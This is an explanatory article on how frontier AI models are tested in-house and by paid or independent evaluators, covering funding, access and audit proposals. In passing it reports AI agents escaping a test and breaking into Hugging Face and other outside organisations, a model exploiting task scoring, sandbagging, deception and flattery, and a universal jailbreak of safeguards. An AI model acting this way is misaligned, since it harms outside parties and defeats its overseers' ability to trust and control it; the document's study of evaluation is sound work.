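# In-house and third-party evaluation of AI systems, and the incentives of paid auditors

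## Who tests frontier AI models, and who pays for it

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. The companies that build them test them for abilities that could cause harm, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons, and for misbehaviour, such as lying to users or doing things nobody asked for. In-house evaluation is testing by the company's own staff. Testing by an organisation that neither builds the model nor answers to its developer is called third-party evaluation, even if the developer pays for it. Results of both kinds usually reach the public in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model.

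Few people outside the field paid attention to this division of labour until the summer of 2026. In July, AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps) escaped an internal test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also attacked outside organisations during tests. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of six companies signed a White House document at the end of September in which they voluntarily pledged to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that the pledges did not specify who would fund the outsiders, how much they could see or what the reporting structure would be.

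One argument for using outside testers is that a company has reasons to go easy on a product it wants to sell. But outsiders usually see less than staff do, some work for several competing developers at once, and some are paid by the company whose model they test. People in the field disagree about which arrangement finds more failures and how payment affects the reports.

### Four ways to find one fault

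*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises an AI system or the organisation that operates it. An evaluation is usually a set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and improvise ways to make the model misbehave. In a penetration test, a practice from computer security, someone with permission tries to break into a system to find its weak points. An audit is broader than any of these. The auditor examines a company's records, technology and claims, and judges whether the claims are true and whether the company's practices meet a stated standard.

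Suppose a developer claims that a filter checks every message to its chatbot for requests to help with a cyberattack, but the filter stops running after the thirtieth message of a conversation. An evaluator sends 500 prepared requests and counts how many get through. The filter gets full marks if all 500 are single questions, because the fault lowers the score only when requests come late in long conversations. A red-teamer keeps talking to the chatbot for an afternoon and notices that the refusals have stopped. A penetration tester attacks the service's software, traces how messages travel through the company's servers and finds a route with no filter. An auditor starts from the developer's claim, asks for the logs and an hour with the responsible engineer, finds thousands of messages with no filter record, and may also ask why nobody at the company had looked.

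The term "audit" has no settled meaning. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a formalised evaluation of a model, which is much narrower than the broad judgement that OpenAI prefers to call an "assessment". The broad sense of "audit" is closer to what accountants mean by it.

### From contract to system card

Contracts between AI developers and outside assessors rarely become public, as Brundage and colleagues note, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its own. The assessor signs a non-disclosure agreement that treats the assessor's own work product and the terms of the contract as confidential. The assessor may use the work for non-commercial research and publication, but must first submit any text to OpenAI and wait for written approval. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, in money or in credits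 for its models, though some decline. It says that payment never depends on the result, which excludes the most direct kind of influence, but it can still refuse to approve what an assessor wants to publish.

By default, OpenAI gives assessors access to what it intends to release or put into production. For tests that need more, it has supplied early checkpoints (saved versions of a model before release), "helpful-only" variants that answer any request however harmful, and the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. But most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access an ordinary user has, according to Brundage and colleagues. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write that a typical engagement still meant testing a checkpoint through an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model.

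The assessor then has to decide what the test should show. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates three claims: that a model can do a certain thing, that a safeguard withstands attack, and that one model outperforms another under equal conditions. The choice of claim governs the computing budget and the "harness", the software that gives the model tools, memory and second attempts. Both can change the result a great deal, and a low score may only mean that the computing budget was too small. In one hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still climbing at the top of the range.

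Testing takes longer when early results are surprising or worrying. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute before it took its present name in February 2025, describes three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. If they turn up something surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual work, such as devising new attacks. Only a large jump in ability or a troubling result leads to the third tier, which is several weeks of full expert red teaming and sometimes a study of whether the model helps people do a dangerous task better. The institute called this approach its ideal and did not claim to follow it every time.

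Tests can also go wrong. OpenAI (2026) described hacking exercises that Irregular, an outside testing firm, meant to isolate from the internet but left connected by mistake. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that website. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July.

Someone has to read what the model did before the assessor can report a number. METR, a non-profit, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, in human working time. It first estimated roughly 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting the scoring, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. OpenAI cites the case as an example of good reporting.

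The draft goes to the developer, which checks it for confidential material and factual errors. This stage can improve the product as well as the text. When outside reviewers examined OpenAI's risk tests for gpt-oss, its downloadable model, OpenAI changed some of its procedure, recorded which suggestions it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. In April 2026, red-teamers at the AI Security Institute took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single method of bypassing its safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem, but the institute was unable to verify the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) complained that the public had to take the company's word.

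The system card comes last and usually summarizes the outside work. Some assessors also publish a longer report. Readers learn little from either about the terms on which the assessors worked. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 to 2 on how fully they disclosed different aspects of the evaluation. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had evaluated, 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how the company had chosen and paid them.

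### Five kinds of tester

The developer funds in-house teams, which have the most access to the model, its training and the people who made it. Outside evaluators depend on the developer for any access beyond the public product.

Irregular is the clearest example of a multi-client firm, one that sells to several companies, often competitors. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, founded it in Tel Aviv in 2023. In August 2026 The Indian Express reported that it had roughly 45 staff and roughly $80 million in venture capital from investors such as Sequoia Capital. Irregular tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta before release, so the error in its test settings affected all three. In a typical run, its staff tell a model that it is in a safe environment and should do whatever it takes to reach a target. They then score how far it gets and recommend safeguards.

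Most of the other well-known outside evaluators are non-profits. The most prominent is METR, a US research organization. Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, started it in 2022 inside another charity, the Alignment Research Center, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Redwood Research, which studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, and Transluce are also non-profits. CNBC groups Apollo Research, known for testing whether models deceive their developers, with these small evaluators, which it says "mostly" operate as non-profits. Donors have paid much of the cost so far, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls their support unpredictable and too small. Non-profits can also accept fees or free credits from developers, and OpenAI offers both to all its assessors.

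The British government funds testing through the AI Security Institute, and the US government through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes can draw on national security expertise that private firms lack. They have tested several models before release, but this testing was by agreement with the developers, who have no obligation to act on the findings.

Uninvited researchers, often academics, work with the public product or with models that anyone can download. Because they have no contract with the developer, they get no privileged access, but they also don't need anyone's approval to publish.

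These arrangements were changing quickly in the second half of 2026. In March one METR employee had spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues count as the first "embedded" assessment of a frontier developer. METR and Redwood then spent six days at OpenAI working on the Hugging Face break-in. By November OpenAI had signed agreements with four organisations for longer work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo is to study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is to examine alignment (whether a model does what its makers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Transluce is to look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which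 studies the inner workings of models, is to analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a specialist contractor's than an auditor's.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents third-party assessment as a complement to internal safety work "in appropriate contexts". *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the AI Evaluator Forum, which represents evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions for independence that cover access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that, for now, developers largely decide what outsiders assess, who does it, who pays and what the public sees. Law has begun to limit this control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires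 its signatories to ensure that qualified independent evaluators test their models, and an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to retain a third party each year to audit their compliance with the statute.

### What the published record contains

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), provides the best count of who does the testing. It lists every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models and traces each one to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, and outside organisations ran the remaining 166 or so. Developers share the same few outside evaluators, some of which receive funding from developers whose models they help to evaluate. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic,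 corporate and government sources and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

The paper is described as a preliminary mapping. The 68% is a share of the tests that developers chose to cite, and it does not directly measure effort, because an automated quiz and a month of red teaming each count once. Including internal tests that never reach a system card would raise the in-house share, while including academic work that no card mentions would lower it. The funding links include only what evaluators and funders disclose, so the count of evaluators with developer money is a minimum.

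Another ICML paper, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), compares how much detail developers and third parties report. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by third parties. They scored each on seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A topic got 0 if the report ignored it, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations 2.64. In a regression, developers scored lower on all seven topics, and their odds of a higher score were about nine to a hundred times lower.

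Much of that gap comes from how the researchers selected the two groups. They found most third-party papers by searching for evaluations of each topic, and kept only peer-reviewed ones. A published paper about bias testing will nearly always describe its bias tests in detail, whereas a developer's report lost points on every topic it left out. The scores also measure detail, not soundness, and the researchers excluded work that METR, Apollo and the AI Security Institute did jointly with developers, because it concerned other risks. The study therefore cannot show that a hired evaluator finds more than an in-house team does.

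Comparing a single developer's reports over time avoids the sampling problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Across the industry, reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. In one of ten interviews with people at for-profit and non-profit developers, the interviewee said that companies keep quiet about the environment because they do not want to look bad. Third parties cannot fill every gap. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labour behind data and moderation, and third parties reported almost nothing on it either, because the developer holds the facts about whom it hired and on what terms.

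## Four views on who should do the testing

Developers argue that they should lead the testing because they know things about their models that outsiders cannot find out without their help. Most of their opponents accept that fact but draw other conclusions from it. Some want private auditors to work inside the companies, see what staff see and answer to a public supervisor. Others object mainly to evaluators being paid by the developer, and would rather rely on charities, public institutes or a common fund. A fourth group thinks that testing models one at a time, whoever does it, mostly reassures people who ought to be alarmed.

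Not everyone holds just one of these views. Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for private auditors, but they also worry a good deal about who pays those auditors. Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, which takes no payment from developers.

### Developers in the lead

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes a process that starts inside the company. Staff test whether a new model has crossed a danger threshold, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. If it has, the company adds safeguards, tests them and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders join where the developer expects to learn something from them. The Forum says they "complement – but do not replace" the internal work.

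The Forum gives outsiders three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation. Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. A reviewer may rerun some of the tests, usually those with surprising results or scores close to a threshold, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. The reviewer can also check whether the test results support the developer's conclusion that the model is safe, looking for mistakes such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. All of this stays within the developer's own framework, and a reviewer who only reads documents about how a safeguard should work may never see it fail.

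Outsiders choose their own methods when the goal is robustness, as in METR's tasks for agents, Apollo's tests for deception and red teaming. A conclusion is more credible when several groups reach it by different methods. The Frontier Model Forum would also accept this work from a company's own employees, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Brundage and colleagues would not, because they think an internal audit department alone is too close to the company to give anyone else assurance.

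In supplementation, outsiders help the developer test its system without checking the developer. For example, a biosecurity specialist designs a test for the developer's staff to use, or an outside team adds capacity in a busy month. Readers who learn from a system card that outside experts took part therefore can't tell whether those experts checked the developer or only helped it.

The Forum wants to leave developers in charge, partly because internal teams know the system and how they built it. It also argues that few outside organisations can do rigorous work, and that without technical standards two evaluators may design their studies so differently that nobody can compare the results. Security is another concern, because assessors may handle training data, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or versions with fewer safeguards. The Forum therefore wants assessors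 to prove that they can protect such material and to receive only what they need.

*Independent Evaluations*, by the US government agency NTIA, adds that pressure on companies to open themselves to outsiders may make their self-examination less rigorous, presumably because engineers write down fewer doubts when they expect strangers to read them. NTIA nevertheless thinks that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be, and that self-assessment is unlikely to be enough.

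In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI gave a more technical reason for keeping the developer close to outside tests. An outsider who builds a poor harness around a model may wrongly report that it lacks an ability, so OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the strongest performance from its models. It asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent. This help can make a test tougher. When the AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, its red-teamers used Codex to build the software that strengthened their attack.

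OpenAI presents Codex as a minimum, and evaluators can do more. But an evaluator who relies on the developer's advice for the setup loses some of the difference in method that the Forum values in outsiders. This seems hard to avoid, since the developer usually knows best how to run its own model.

### Private auditors under a public supervisor

Brundage and colleagues start from the people who have to rely on a developer's claims, such as customers, investors, insurers and governments. Publishing everything would not settle their doubts, because most of them could not interpret the details. Companies also have good reasons to keep some details secret, and a full account of how a filter catches requests about weapons would help people get past it. So somebody has to examine the secret material on everyone else's behalf and publish a conclusion they can trust.

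Critics of in-house testing give two reasons why a company should not test its own models. The first is groupthink, the tendency of people in a close-knit team to keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. An outsider has no part in the team's consensus and may know about risks that nobody on the team has studied. The second is a conflict of interest, because the company that wants to launch the model also decides whether it is safe to launch. Managers may press the safety team to test less or sign off early to meet the release date. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said in a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

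Part of the benefit might come before an auditor arrives, because a developer that expects an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier. Brundage and colleagues also point to problems that the British and American government institutes found before release and developers then fixed. Those cases show that outside testers can find faults, but not that more in-house testing would have missed them.

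An in-house team cannot compare companies. An auditor with several clients may notice the same safeguard failing at three of them, or take a good practice from a mature company to one that is just starting. What auditors learn from the strongest models could also help them test weaker models that reach the same abilities a year later. For this to work, most companies have to take part, because if only the careful ones do, they bear the burden and the riskiest developers go unexamined.

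The argument is also economic. Without audits, a careless developer can make the same safety claims as a careful one and spend less, which puts the careful one at a disadvantage. A credible audit would let customers tell them apart. A hospital or a bank could rely on one shared assessment instead of hiring its own specialists to test every model, and an insurer could charge companies more for cover if they use unaudited models.

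The auditors in this plan would examine the whole company, including how it protects model weights from theft, who can delay a release, and which unannounced models its staff use. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much an auditor has verified and how much they have taken on trust. Auditors would choose their own methods and could widen the inquiry if they found something unexpected. Companies could correct errors and object to findings, and the auditors would record the objections.

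Governments could do this work themselves, and to some extent already do. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most of them can hire enough experts, keep up with new models and sustain access to confidential material for years. They also see a risk in concentrating power, because a state that writes the rules, enforces them and runs national security policy would gain still more control over AI if it also did all the auditing. So they want a system that is "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen". Public authorities would set minimum requirements for independence and competence, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones. They have in mind something like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

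Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that financial auditing, which already works more or less this way, has failed badly, with auditors missing or tolerating the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. They put part of the blame on audit firms that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. Paying the same fee whatever the result does not solve the problem, because an auditor may still hope for the next contract. Brundage and colleagues recommend urgent research into alternatives, with some progress by the end of 2026, but do not recommend a particular way of paying auditors.

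### Keeping the developer's money out

Other writers would deal with payment first. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie argue that small assessors easily come to depend on one company's contracts, and that this can make them less critical even without any fraud. An assessor may also own shares in a developer after working there, or hope for a job there later. They cite as a warning Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

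Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Developers would still supply most of the money, but no company could use it to reward or punish its own assessor. Their model is the German inspection association TÜV. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and it became the first TÜV. Koivula and Tlaie want the AI industry to do the same before its first disaster.

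METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR argues that this leaves it free to choose its research and helps keep its results accurate. However, developers give it a large amount of free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

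Turning down fees may make a charity such as METR more independent but less able to find subtle faults. Barnes, METR's founder, explained in an appeal for donations that developers' arguments for the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of training. To judge those arguments, METR needs people who could otherwise work for the developers, and it has to compete with what the developers pay. The amount it can raise therefore limits how many such people it can hire.

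Barnes did not claim that METR was free of conflicting incentives. She mentioned the free access and said that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. METR no longer accepts donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

The need for access may matter more than any fee. An evaluator who takes no money still needs the developer's cooperation to see the next model, and Brundage and colleagues think this could lead assessors to avoid or soften unwelcome findings. One defence is to have other work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unpleasant for Redwood but would not threaten its existence, because it does not depend much on them. This helps Redwood speak freely, though it would still lack inside access to any company that shut it out.

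A public institute can operate without fees or donors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein and colleagues (2024) compared who does the auditing in nine other regulatory regimes. They recommended that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those in which the examiner sees some or all of a model's inner workings. Such tests involve sensitive information and serious risks, and checking a developer's claims is expensive. Private firms could do more routine work under public oversight, such as tests through the ordinary interface and audits of security and governance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) summarises the rule by saying that private auditors should work where risk and sensitivity are low and the volume of work is high, and public auditors with security clearance should handle critical risks. Brundage and colleagues would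 leave private firms far more of the dangerous work.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) treat who writes the tests as a separate decision from who runs them, though they admit that the boundary is sometimes blurred. They consider four possible developers (governments, governments working with contractors, third parties funded by grants, and the AI companies) and offer nine criteria for choosing among them. Letting a company write the tests can create a conflict of interest even if an independent body later runs them, because the company can leave out questions that might reflect badly on it.

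In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic had named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and would pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilot projects with non-profits that would use their own money.

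### The case against evaluations

Some of the harshest critics of outside evaluators want to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They have argued on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, that these evaluators put the burden of proof in the wrong place. In 2023 many leading experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, though they disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. The critics argue that if specialists cannot rule out that a research programme will kill everyone, the company should have to show that it won't before continuing.

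Evaluators start from the opposite assumption, that a company may continue until someone shows that a particular model is dangerous. This leaves charities and public bodies to prove the danger, with less money and less access than the company. A good test result also cannot provide the proof of safety that the critics want. The AI Security Institute itself has written that it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

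The critics add that discovering a dangerous ability protects nobody unless someone is required to act on the finding. They knew of no model that an outside evaluation had blocked or delayed, and thought the money and talent would have done more good in a campaign for legislation. They also see evaluators as part of the industry's social world. Developers decide which evaluators get access and on what confidentiality terms, and staff move between the two. When evaluators say nothing about extinction, politicians may conclude that the situation is not urgent.

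Defenders of evaluation replied that the European Union, California, New York and other places do have laws on AI, and that evaluators helped to get some of them passed. Legislators also find it easier to require a test that someone has already developed. Experts are scarce, so some movement of staff between companies and evaluators is hard to avoid, as it is in financial regulation. And people who want a new law need evidence to persuade legislators to pass it, whoever ought to carry the burden of proof.

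One defender compared the situation to US drug regulation, where the burden shifted to manufacturers only after decades of weaker rules. But as Brundage and colleagues recount, the US began requiring approval before sale after a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and added further requirements after the thalidomide tragedy. The AI industry may not get the chance to learn in stages like this, because it might cause human extinction.

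METR had conceded part of the criticism before the critics made it. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024), it denied that it had audited GPT-4 or Claude, or had provided meaningful oversight of either. Its early work consisted of informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody had formally promised to consider the results before release. Its testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (adapt it with further training) and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR described its main purpose as developing methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use. This answers the charge that METR claimed too much, but developers and journalists can still overstate its involvement.

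Anton Leicht supports evaluations but fears that politics will ruin them. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, he complained that companies kept releasing models along with alarming results, and that nothing followed. He argued that if the results mean a model is dangerous now, evaluators should be calling loudly for the company to stop. If they only show where the technology is heading, as Leicht believed, dramatic publicity will damage evaluators' credibility before the real danger arrives, because opponents of regulation will cite each harmless release as evidence of another false alarm.

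Leicht also noticed that the same result can confirm opposite beliefs. If a model deceives its operators after testers tell it to pursue a goal no matter what, people already worried about deception see a dangerous ability, while sceptics see a model following instructions. Leicht wanted more tests of what models tend to do unprompted, although headlines about frightening abilities suit both the media and developers who like to advertise how powerful their products are.

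Leicht wants evaluations to end with a clearer recommendation, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits, which someone other than the evaluator could make. He also wants testing separated from advocacy. He observed that the same donors often supported evaluators and the policy groups that wanted laws requiring evaluations, so opponents could accuse both of lobbying for their own income. He would prefer for-profit evaluation companies with less of a mission, whose customers would be governments and civil society groups. METR, by contrast, regards its donors and mission as part of what makes it trustworthy. Both worry about the influence of money, but Leicht is concerned about money from people who want stricter rules.

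The Illinois statute and the European code of practice now require some outside scrutiny, which weakens the complaint that evaluations are purely voluntary. Leicht's main point still holds, because requiring a test does not oblige anyone to act on the result. Researchers also question what the tests can show. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it was very difficult to ensure that results were informative about a model outside the particular settings of the test. Anka Reuel of Stanford added that testing several agents that work together introduces more sources of variation than testing single models. Both problems also affect in-house tests, so they are more a reason to avoid relying on test scores than to object to any one kind of tester.

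### Finding facts and judging risk

Shlegeris thinks testing is at least two jobs, though much of this debate treats it as one. "Fact generation" means producing evidence, for example by trying to break into a company's servers or measuring how well a model writes attack code. "Evidence analysis" means judging what the available evidence implies about the risk. The two jobs may require quite different skills. A penetration tester can find a way into the server that holds the model weights without having any opinion on whether theft would lead to catastrophe. Shlegeris sees no particular use in having that tester work for the organisation that makes the overall judgement.

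He expects that, in the period of greatest danger, the companies will report most of the relevant facts and third parties will produce only a small share. The analyst would then mostly work with facts from other people, several steps removed from any test. Shlegeris finds it odd that so many papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, treat the two jobs as one.

Brundage and colleagues partly answer this by allowing a lead auditor to hire specialists and combine their findings. Different people then do the two jobs, while one organisation remains responsible for the result. Shlegeris's distinction also doesn't match the Forum's categories. The Forum uses "confirmation" both for repeating a developer's tests, which generates facts, and for reviewing the developer's reasoning, which is analysis of evidence.

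If a company pays a firm to attack its servers, another expert can check any break-in the firm reports. Readers will find it much harder to check an analyst's claim that the overall risk is low, particularly when the analyst relied on facts that the company will not release. The analyst turns private evidence into a public conclusion, and readers have to trust the analyst. Shlegeris calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an insult and plans to replace the phrase. It therefore seems sensible to worry more about who pays the analyst than about who pays the tester, although a tester can also choose not to report some break-ins.

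### Where the views part

The Forum wants to share the minimum necessary with outsiders, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to training records, internal decisions and the people who made them. By October 2026 Anthropic was giving one evaluator, METR, access well beyond the Forum's minimum. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six METR researchers received company computers, office space and the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Staff may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories but cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the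 lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good justification. Shlegeris sees the appeal, because otherwise a company with something to hide does better by saying nothing. But when AI Lab Watch, a project that rates developers, gave Google a poor security score because it had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind found the ratings less credible. A score meant to encourage openness may differ from one that reflects the evaluator's best guess at the risk.

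The views also differ on how broad testing should be. The Forum's report covers models and their safeguards and leaves aside wider auditing of companies. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should study the company, because a model can be dangerous before anyone releases it. Broader audits need more people. Jacob Krell of the security vendor Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and he expected the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His evidence was his own experience of auditing large computer systems. Staffing is also part of the developers' case for in-house testing, since a company has many more people who already know where to look.

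Cross-client learning, in which an evaluator uses what it learned at one company to help another, is central to the case for private auditors. The Forum leaves the sharing of findings to future work because protocols would have to protect commercial secrets. Shlegeris sees a conflict between learning from companies and comparing them in public. Rankings put pressure on the worst performers, but they also discourage companies from telling evaluators anything unflattering. METR deliberately made the companies in its *Frontier Risk Report* very hard to compare.

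Almost everyone agrees that an evaluator's fee should not depend on the result. They disagree about whether that is enough, or whether the developer's money must go through a common fund or be excluded altogether. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and that somebody has to pay for it.

Most of these arguments also use examples from other industries, and each side chooses its own. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Krell replied that banks get larger teams, rotating staff and decades of established process. Another difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Koivula and Tlaie cite boilers as an encouraging example and Enron as a warning. Brundage and colleagues cite aviation, where they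 blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification. They also cite penetration testing, where testers can cooperate with companies even while attacking their systems.

Frontier AI differs from these fields in ways that could matter. Developers change their models so often that an audit's conclusions may be misleading within days or weeks, and there is no agreement on how large a change should require a new audit. There are also very few frontier developers to audit. Rules in other professions often treat reliance on one client as a threat to a firm's independence once that client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. Brundage and colleagues therefore doubt that an auditor who specialises in frontier AI could easily stay below such a limit.

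## What in-house testers can see, and the pressure they work under

Developers are mostly right that their staff know the models best, although much of that knowledge comes from files and systems that a company could let outsiders use. Staff may still be unable to act on what they find, as in the well-documented case of Boeing's 737 MAX.

### What staff have and outsiders usually lack

An outside evaluator normally receives one model, or a few versions of it, but the company has many more systems. Brundage and colleagues list research models, checkpoints, previews for business partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An evaluator may correctly find that the main product is well controlled and still miss a riskier system that only employees use. Company staff are at least in a position to know that the other systems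 exist.

Evaluators also differ in how much of a model they can see. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use three access levels in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests to the model, reads the replies and gets only basic documentation. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigned to each word it might have written, and often permission to fine-tune it. White-box access is full access to the weights, the architecture, the training data, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes a request) and the company's own test findings.

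A black-box tester learns only about the requests they think of trying. They may also misjudge why the model gave a bad answer, because they don't know how it was designed. Access to the model's weights and activations can help testers find the cause. It can also help them investigate sandbagging, in which a model scores lower on a test than it could. Sandbagging is hard to distinguish from a real lack of ability by looking only at the model's replies.

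Other kinds of access help testers find other faults. Fine-tuning a model, or testing a version without safeguards, gives them a better idea of the worst it could do if the safeguards failed. If a model has started flattering its users, testers with access to the training data can look for examples that rewarded flattery, and those with access to intermediate versions can check when the flattery began. Records of earlier tests can reveal whether the company reported only its better results.

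In-house testers can also look up how the company has set up the software around a model. A developer can make a service more dangerous without changing the model itself, by adding a tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' requests to a different model. An outsider who tested last month's settings, or a test copy that never matched the real service, could not detect the difference. A model can also refuse a harmful request in a single chat but help with it when software divides the work into many small steps. Staff can read reports of past incidents too, including failures of models that the company never released.

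In-house testers also have more time with a model than outsiders, who may get only a few weeks. They can criticize tests while colleagues are still designing them, when criticism is most useful.

Testers who know a system well can still make mistakes. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outsiders who repeat a company's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as a programming error, a hidden bias in the scoring method, or a model's surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording that the original team never tried. To repeat a test properly, however, outsiders need the company to give them a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the procedure, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum says this is often difficult, because some of the details are trade secrets and the same model can answer the same question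 differently each time.

In-house staff don't see everything. An engineer who knows one model very well may know nothing about a training run in another department. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company that cannot account for how it uses its computing power may not fully understand its own activities.

Much of the insiders' advantage therefore depends on access rather than employment, and Anthropic has already given METR a good deal of that access. Years of experience with a system are harder to transfer.

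### How much an auditor takes on trust

The more access an auditor has, the less they have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are easiest to understand by what the auditor still accepts without checking at each one.

At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. The audit lasts from a few weeks to a few months and covers one system. The auditor tests several versions through an API, can switch some of the filters on and off, and gets a limited amount of confidential information. With this access, the auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, or glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor will probably not find out if the documents misdescribe what employees do, or if the company has an undisclosed model.

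A level 2 audit takes months. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, interviews staff in several departments, reads the records of release decisions, and confirms that the model being examined is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work and selective reporting of good results. The auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them.

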